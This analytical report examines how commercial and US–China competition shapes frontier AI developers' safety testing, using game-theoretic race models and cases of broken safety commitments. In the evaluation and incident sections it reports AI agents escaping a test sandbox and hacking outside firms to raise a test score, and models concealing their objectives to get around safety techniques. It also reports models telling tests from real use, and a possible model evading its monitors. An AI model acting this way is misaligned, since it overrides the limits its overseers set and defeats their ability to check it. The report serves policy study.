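# How Market and Geopolitical Competition Shape AI Safety Practice and Its Evidence Base

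## The competitors, their safety work and the evidence about it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors and staff, and governments compete for the economic and military advantage that AI may give them. The companies also do much of the work of checking whether their own models are dangerous. That work takes time, money and computing power that a company could use to release its next model sooner. Observers disagree about whether competition weakens this checking or strengthens it by rewarding the developer that customers trust most.

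A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its safety practice is what it does to find and reduce the risks of those models: testing, safeguards, security, monitoring, and decisions to delay or withhold a model.

### Who competes

Three American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three, though xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. In China, dozens of companies make competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and smaller firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model it trained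 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks the Chinese companies compete as hard with one another as with the Americans. If a plan to ease the competitive pressure relied on promises from one or two of them, all the others would still be free to press on.

American and Chinese developers also tend to release their models differently. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and cut a user off. Many Chinese developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 闫 (2026) presented such releases as a way to bring cheap, advanced AI to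 poorer countries. Kimi K3 also attracted American users. According to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which runs the Firefox browser, switched to it for many daily tasks within days of its launch.

Open-weight models raise safety problems of their own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, points out that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring it. Open models also roughly limit how long a closed developer can usefully delay a release. According to *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed frontier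 in cyber capabilities. If a closed developer held back a model with strong hacking skills for much longer than that, a downloadable model of similar skill would probably appear first.

The US government is a customer of the AI companies, though not always a friendly one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still fighting over the label in court in October. The White House has also become a gatekeeper for the industry, a role that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces to April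 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. American officials share the companies' fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. According to Gul, though, China cares more about spreading practical AI through its economy than about reaching artificial general intelligence, so the two countries may not be competing for quite the same thing.

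### The money

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total is slightly imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as those two. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). It has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). It will need much more revenue or new capital to do so.

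Customers can also leave quickly. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others, but also noted claims that summer is usually slow.

### One model from training to release

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Safety work belongs in every stage, and a manager trying to meet a launch date could reduce it in any of them.

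1. Staff collect and clean the training data. They can remove harmful material at this point, including text that contains dangerous knowledge. The work is laborious, and a team in a hurry will filter more coarsely.
2. In pre-training, the model picks up general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer has to guard the weights against theft and can stop along the way to test what the model can already do, but every stop leaves costly chips idle.
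3. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. A deadline can end that loop a few rounds early, or tempt someone to relax the specification. It can also squeeze the days left for outside testers.
4. Developers then build the model into a product, with an interface, tools such as web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Tests of the bare model do not cover the finished system, so a feature that arrives late may go out with little testing.
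5. Next comes the decision to release: to whom, how widely, and whether to release at all. Here the commercial cost of caution is easiest to see, since each week of delay is a week in which customers can try a rival's model. Companies may also put a model to work internally, where outsiders know very little about how they use it.
6. After release, developers watch how people use the model and fix what goes wrong. No launch date hangs over this stage, but the next model competes for the same staff. A developer that has published its weights can do much less here.

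Developers do sometimes pause their work. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Testing therefore needs its own security, which is extra work that a rushed team might try to avoid.

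### Tests and the documents about them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, it might measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps of growing a pathogen, or test whether the model tries to deceive its overseers.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards before release. Several developers added safeguards for this reason in 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework that year. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and a company can rewrite a voluntary framework when it likes, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the commitments into law.

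A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The card is often the fullest public account of that work, but the company that writes it also wants to sell the model. This conflict of interest is the main reason for third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its claims about risk. METR, an American nonprofit, is one such evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute does similar work.

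### What competition could change, and how anyone would find out

Competition could lead companies to shorten tests or bring releases forward, and governments to drop rules for fear of handicapping their own industry. It could also limit what outsiders know, because a company in a close race has reason to keep its methods and bad results to itself. If a developer tested thoroughly but published nothing, outsiders could not tell it from one that had hardly tested. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models, and least of all about those in internal use.

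What people do know about AI risk comes from several kinds of evidence, each with a weakness.

- Company tests cover the newest models, with the fullest access. But the models are getting harder to test. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their makers intend) "may decline as a result," Nolan reported.
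- Outside tests reduce the conflict of interest. The evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the model and for enough time with it.
- Academic studies publish methods that others can check, but they are slow. Even the synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, which appeared in February 2026, drew only on evidence from before December 2025, and so could take no account of Claude Mythos or of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test.
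- Incident reports record things that really happened, but only the ones that somebody noticed and disclosed. Scams and fraud with AI-generated content are well documented, for example, yet good data on how common they are remain scarce.
- Expert judgement can reach risks that have not yet occurred. It is also very hard to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a figure that nobody can compare with a record of past cases.

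Pre-release results from both company and outside tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, a further problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. One cause is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing. The gap also makes safety practice harder to measure, because a developer could run twice as many tests as it did a year earlier and learn less from them.

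### The comparison with a less competitive world

Competition diverts a developer's safety practice if that practice differs from what it would have been with less competition. This definition covers changes in either direction. For example, developers that compete for trust might test more than they otherwise would.

The definition requires specifying what "less" competition means, a step that is easy to skip. It could mean a single frontier developer, the same companies as now but with a year's lead between each and the next, or a binding agreement among all of them to slow down. Safety practice might differ in each case. A single developer, for instance, would have time to spare but would face no pressure from a rival with a better safety record to use that time well.

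Nobody can observe how frontier developers would act without competition. They all face rivals, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and competition has grown while many other influences on safety work have also changed. If someone discovered that Anthropic had tested its models for fewer days in the summer of 2026, when its growth slowed and rivals' models improved, competition would be one obvious explanation. Another would be that staff ran the same tests faster with help from Claude, which Anthropic had disclosed in June was writing more than 80% of its internal code. The OpenAI escape in July also gave every developer a reason to test more, so the change in testing days would not isolate the effect of competition.

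Slow or weak safety work may also have causes other than competition. Researchers do not yet understand well how models work internally, so even a developer with no rivals could not run some of the tests people want. Managers may doubt that the danger is real. A monopolist might also underinvest in safety because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company, an effect economists call an externality.

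Anthropic's share prospectus, the document it had to file before selling stock, shows how easily competition can be confused with other causes of safety problems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. This warning about speed is evidence about competition only if Anthropic would have gone more slowly without competitors. Mowshowitz's reading of the same prospectus, that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry, bears more directly on competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar argument in a 2026 petition, which cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

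Statements like these are the most direct testimony about how companies would have acted without competition. They deserve some weight because insiders know what their companies argue about, but insiders also have a motive to blame rivals for a pace they might have chosen anyway. Internal records from the time would be stronger evidence, for instance one in which someone cited a competitor's launch date as the reason for cutting tests short, but companies have little incentive to publish them.

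## Why competition can lead developers to cut safety, and when it does not

When insiders say that no company can slow down alone, they rely on four premises.

1. Safety work costs time, unless a company can run its tests alongside other work.
2. Releasing first pays. Economists call the lasting gain from releasing before one's rivals a first-mover advantage.
3. Much of the harm from a bad release is an externality, so the company has little reason to count it.
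4. No developer can bind its rivals. Each sets its own schedule without any assurance that the others will wait.

Together, these four premises can produce a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety effort because its rivals may lower theirs. But each premise can hold more or less strongly. A company would have little reason to accept much danger for a small first-mover advantage, for instance. A game with invented numbers helps show how strongly the premises must hold to produce a race.

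### A game with two firms

In a simple example, two firms share a market worth 100. Each can test its model before release, or release early without testing. If both do the same thing, each gets 50. If one releases early while the other tests, the early firm gets 70 and the other gets 30. Testing removes all danger. An untested release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs the firm 50 and everyone else 950, so a firm that releases early expects to lose 5 from a disaster. The table shows one firm's expected result, with its rival's in brackets.

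| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 (50) | 30 (65) |
| Firm releases early | 65 (30) | 45 (45) |

If its rival tests, the firm gets 65 by releasing early and 50 by testing. If its rival releases early, the firm gets 45 by also releasing early and 30 by testing. Releasing early is better by 15 either way, so both firms do so and get 45 each, though they would have got 50 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better with one choice whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both make that choice than when neither does.

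Each untested release causes people outside the firms an expected loss of 95, so two releases cause a loss of 190, nearly twice the value of the whole market. Each firm loses only 5, so the firms have only a weak incentive to avoid this outcome.

A firm in this game releases early if the market it gains is worth more than its expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by what the firm would lose in one. The gain here is 20 (70 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 30) and the expected loss is 5. Testing becomes the better choice if the expected loss rises enough or the gain shrinks enough.

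If a court made the firm liable for more than 200, a fifth of the total harm of 1,000, its expected loss would exceed 20 and it would test. But a firm earning 50 to 70 in this market can't pay 200 unless it has other assets or insurance. If it would go bankrupt instead, increasing its liability changes nothing. Liability may therefore work worst for the largest disasters.

If liability stays at 50, testing is the better choice when an early release takes less than 5 from the rival, meaning the market splits more evenly than 55 to 45. This could happen if customers switched easily or distrusted untested models, which is the hope behind a race to the top.

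In this game, a developer can skip tests even without competition, because others bear most of the expected harm (an externality). A monopolist would get 100 whenever it released, so it would test to avoid its own expected loss of 5. But if testing cost it 10 in lost sales, it would release early, leaving everyone else with an expected loss of 95.

### When a disaster hurts both firms

An AI disaster would probably hurt other AI companies as well as the one that caused it, because customers might abandon the whole industry or a government might shut it down. This shared risk would not necessarily make companies more careful.

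If each disaster also costs the other firm 50, each firm expects 40 rather than 45 when both release early. Neither has any more reason to test, because a firm can't prevent its rival's disaster by testing its own model. Early release is still better by 15, so the firms are in the same prisoner's dilemma but lose more when both release early.

The analysis changes if each firm loses 300 in a disaster and both models contain the same hidden flaw. At most one disaster can then happen, and once one firm has released its model untested, a second untested release adds no risk.

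| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 (50) | 0 (40) |
| Firm releases early | 40 (0) | 20 (20) |

If the rival tests, the firm does better by testing too (50 against 40). If the rival releases early, the firm does better by also releasing early (20 against 0), since the disaster would hit it anyway. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone.

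In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by releasing early even if it is certain its rival will test, so only a penalty or an enforceable agreement will stop it. In the stag hunt, a firm prefers to test if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is high enough, which with these numbers means above two in three. Letting each firm see the other's testing might be enough to get both to test.

In a stag hunt, one optimistic firm can still lead both firms to release early. If its managers put the chance of disaster at 5% instead of 10%, they expect 55 from releasing early against a rival that tests, compared with 50 from testing too. They release early, and their more worried rival then does best to follow. Their decision depends on the risk they perceive. RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled a race between nations using the same trade-off between perceived risks and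 the perceived benefits of being first, and concluded that the incentives favour acceleration.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as many commentators describe it, can depend on the probability of doom. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the label and gives readers sliders to enter their own estimate of that probability.

A larger potential catastrophe does not always deter firms from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that its size has no effect on when players deploy, because the same risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. The right-hand column of the second table shows this effect, since the 0 and the 20 both include an expected loss of 30. If the shared loss doubled to 600, a firm whose rival had released early would expect −10 by also releasing early and −30 by testing,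 so it would still release early. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result in a larger model. Once the market is big enough, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

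The risk of catastrophe has no effect on a firm's decision only if the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not that firm also releases an untested model. If the two models have separate flaws, each with a 10% chance of causing disaster, a second untested release raises the total chance from 10% to 19%. Suppose the firms suffer the shared loss only once, even if both models fail. If that loss is below 200, both firms release early. If it is between 200 and about 222, they are in a stag hunt, where each firm does best by matching its rival. Above 222, each firm tests regardless of what its rival does.

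The same three-part pattern appears when firms can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's development gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a set of choices in which neither firm would gain by changing its own choice alone). If the risk is intermediate, racing and holding back are both equilibria. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. In this model, selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without government intervention when the risk is intermediate or high.

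This is not very reassuring, because "low" means low relative to the firms' profits, so the firms may race at a level of risk that everyone else would find appalling. Faster safety research also helps less than one might hope, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can go.

### How many teams there are, and what they know

Developers can cut safety by degrees instead of choosing only whether to test, and they may have several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this case with n teams. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

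A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. The weight of skill in a team's score is μ. Cutting safety can raise the score by at most 1, so skill decides most races when μ is large, and cutting safety decides most when μ is small.

If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

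- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s × e. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- If the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which gives a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least e × n. When μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If μ rises to 2, two teams take full precautions and the probability falls to zero.

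In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. A team suffers from its own safety cuts only if it wins, which happens less often when it has more rivals, but each cut still adds the same amount to its chance of winning. Enmity between teams matters just as much. The teams can't shift the harm onto outsiders, yet they still cut safety because they hate to lose.

Armstrong and his co-authors then asked what happens as the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams cut corners in the hope of catching up, and a team with skill x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. If every team knows everyone's skill, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, also capped at 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's skill, 50% if each knows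 only its own, and 52% if all skills are public. The paper's abstract describes this increase in danger with knowledge as surprising.

The paper's own formulas show exceptions to that summary. Making skill public can reduce the danger. With two teams, enmity between teams (e) of 0.5 and a weight on skill relative to safety (μ) of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own skill and 67% when every team's skill is public. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. With private skill, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the winner out of five is rarely weak.

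The paper is also not a good argument for secrecy between today's developers, because its teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh get the opposite result when firms can respond. A firm whose progress stays hidden until it deploys a model can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so it has more to gain by breaking off mutual restraint. Their model seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who watch and react to each other and use unreleased models internally.

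*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the older model to companies and linked enmity, meaning how much a company minds losing, to first-mover advantage. A company might mind losing less if coming second still paid well, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy it depends on. A windfall clause, a promise by companies to share out extraordinary profits, would presumably lower enmity by making the prize smaller.

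### Testing, waiting and the fear of missing out

Releasing an AI model is also a way to find out whether it is safe, which gives each company a reason to let someone else go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study this incentive in *AI Safety and Competition*, using a two-period economic model. A firm can release its AI model in the first period, or hold it back for beta testing (trials before the public release) and decide in the second period whether to release it. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only some of the time. Release always reveals whether the model is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays its liability and withdraws the model.

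They start with a single firm and ask how much liability it should bear. Full liability turns out to be too much. A firm that ignores harm to others also ignores benefits to others, so if it paid for all the harm while customers kept part of the benefit, it would be too cautious. The two omissions balance when

L = D/(1 + C),

where L is the firm's liability, D is the total harm and C is the customers' benefit for each unit of the firm's profit. Take the total harm of 1,000 from the worked game. If customers gained as much as the firm, the right liability would be 500. If they gained nine times as much, it would be 100.

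This formula corrects the externality but leaves firms with an incentive to release before their rivals. In the worked game, two firms with a liability of 100 would each expect to lose 10 by releasing early but gain 20 of the market, so they would skip the tests. Choi and his co-authors likewise treat competition as a second problem with its own remedies. They add a rival and assume that a firm that releases alone keeps more than half the market in the second period. They also allow the two models' risks to be correlated, since AI companies build their systems in similar ways and a flaw in one is likely to appear in another.

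An example with perfect tests shows how correlation affects a firm's decision to wait for test results. Two firms each have a model with a 55% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe model loses its firm as much as a safe one earns a monopolist in one period. If that amount is 1, a firm that releases immediately while the other waits expects to lose 0.1 in the first period (a 45% chance of gaining 1 and a 55% chance of losing 1). The firms would earn more in total if both waited, but a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the later market, instead of 50%, if both models turn out to be safe.

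With full correlation, both models are safe 45% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.135 (0.3 × 0.45). That exceeds the expected first-period loss of 0.1, so both firms release at once, whatever they expect of each other. With independent risks, both models are safe only about 20% of the time and the head start is worth about 0.06, so neither firm would release first. But each would release if it expected its rival to, because the two would then split the market and the first-period loss, and each would expect to lose only 0.05. The paper calls this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It resembles a stag hunt, since both firms would be better off if both held back, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to.

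When tests are less reliable, correlation can have the reverse effect. If both models share the same flaws, one firm's release is a free and perfect test of the other's model. Suppose tests catch 80% of unsafe models, each model has a 59% chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. By the paper's formulas, if one firm goes first while the other waits and watches, the first expects to earn about 0.07 and the second 0.16. If both wait for their own test results, each expects 0.10. So neither goes first, even though their combined profit would be higher if one did.

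The paper calls this insufficient entry because it lowers the firms' joint profits, but the public may be better off. If a disaster would do enough damage to society, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society does best when both firms wait. As the chance that a model is unsafe rises, the firms typically go from releasing too early, to releasing too little to maximize their joint profits, to not releasing untested models at all, with or without a rival.

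All this depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model, and withdrawing any model is useless after an irrecoverable disaster. Choi and his co-authors suggest public support for open-weight models as one way to reduce first-mover advantages, but if it worked, it would also increase the number of models that cannot be withdrawn.

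### How much difference the rivals make

The models described so far explain why firms might hurry, but not how much of their speed comes from rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate rivalry from other causes. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives early has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

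Going slower gives safety research more time. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the total hazard (roughly, the risk that builds up over the period) before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, 0.25% would be enough to make up for getting the money a month later. For a lab in a race the figure is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 8.3%. Impatience supplies 0.25 points of it, and another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, against 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

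These results come from assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real world. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set κ at the value that would make them do so. This attributes to the contest whatever speed the other two causes could not explain, so the contest's dominance largely follows from how he set up the model, as he acknowledges.

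His comparison of catastrophe probabilities is less one-sided. Removing the contest closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if he does it first, but only 39% if he removes the externality first. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives everything it gains from speed three times as much weight relative to the danger. Anyone who attributes a fixed percentage of AI risk to competition should therefore say what they assume happens to the externality.

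I would expect one of Gan's other findings to depend less on the calibration, though its size surely does.

In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if capability research had stayed at 50%. A rule that requires more safety work without limiting capability research could therefore lose part of its effect.

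In this model, adding labs raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, so limiting computing power could reduce safety.

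The two papers differ on whether one company's restraint would lead its rivals to slow down. According to the UChicago Harris paper, if a company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Nobody has measured this ratio, so a company that claims its caution would be pointless, or that rivals would follow it, is assuming what the ratio is.

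### What anyone could measure

First-mover advantage matters in nearly all of these models and is probably the easiest factor in them to measure. Analysts could track how many customers a developer gains by releasing ahead of a rival, and how many of them it keeps after the rival catches up. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a large advantage: users supply data that improves the model, developers can use a better model to help build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits. They also cite doubts about how strong the data effect is, and none of these arguments provides an estimate of the advantage's size.

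The limited evidence from the market is mixed. The quick switch to Kimi K3 by Mozilla's technology chief suggests that an early lead may not last. The 70/30 split in the worked game might then hold for a few weeks instead of years, and would justify taking much less risk. But when customers switch that easily, a developer that is late with a good model also loses them immediately.

Researchers could estimate part of the correlation between models by running the same attacks on several companies' systems and counting how often they all fail. Liability is harder to estimate because, although lawyers can read the statutes, no court has yet set damages for a catastrophe caused by AI. There is no obvious way to measure enmity between developers or how much skill matters.

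The probability of disaster is the most serious gap, because it strongly affects whether the remedies work. In the worked game, if the probability is 10%, firms will test once their liability exceeds 200. If it is 1%, the threshold rises to 2,000, twice the total harm. Even a firm liable for all the damage would then release early, because it would expect to pay 10 in damages and take 20 from its rival, with no benefit to anyone else.

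## What commercial pressure has done to company safety practice

Economic models of an AI race predict that a developer will cut safety work when the reward for speed is large enough. Outsiders cannot watch a company make that choice, but companies publish safety promises and release their products on known dates. Anyone can therefore check whether a company kept a promise when it launched a product and, if not, what reason it gave and whether it mentioned competitors.

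### Testing times and late reports

Complaints about shorter testing centre on OpenAI. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that the company had shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the faster tests to newer training methods, which let the company improve its models more often. OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. The framework does not name competition as the reason, but a company without rivals could have saved up several improvements and tested them together.

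A company can loosen its testing schedule without making the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of dangerous-capability tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some of the tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try a question several times. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. This weakened the written commitment but may well have improved the tests.

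The time spent on testing also doesn't show whether a bad result could have stopped a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to its system card, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the filter that screens for dangerous hacking help. They found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a whole range of forbidden requests past the filter. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other defences, such as suspending abusive accounts, made the release safe enough, and it promised to fix the weaknesses later. That judgement may have been right, but readers can't tell from the number of hours what the testers would have had to find to delay the launch.

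Other companies have released models without the tests or reports they had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases, and Gallagher describes three of them for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

| Case | Promise | What happened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, update to Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities" | The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new risk evaluation | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied; Google later added that it had run further tests |
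| xAI, safety framework (2025) | Publish one by February 2025, after a summit in Seoul | xAI published a draft full of placeholders, then a fuller version six months late | None reported |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Never deploy a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a model that scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |

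Neither company cited competition as a reason. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model since the update. If so, the public report was seven days late. Pressure to launch quickly could have caused the delay, but so could poor communication between two teams.

The Grok case is harder to excuse. Coding models increasingly act on their own, so dishonesty may matter more in them than in a chatbot. xAI faced much the same rivals as Google and Anthropic, which suggests competition alone doesn't determine how a company behaves. A company's position in the race might matter too, since a developer that is behind may take fewer safety precautions to catch up, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

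### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

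Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk." This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the 2025 framework classifies models by their capabilities before safeguards and still forbids releasing a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. However, OpenAI did replace a fixed limit with its own judgement. It also said it would handle the risk of manipulation through its terms of service and usage monitoring.

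The best argument for the clause is that holding back a model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. This is persuasive when two models are close substitutes, for instance if both would give a novice the same instructions for growing a pathogen, but less so when each model brings its own dangers, because the second release then adds to the total risk. OpenAI's conditions would keep it from becoming the least careful developer, but it could still lower its standard in response to a less careful one.

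### The charge over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. For such models, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills could get around the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The accusation has legal weight because California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability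 to work for long periods without human direction, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

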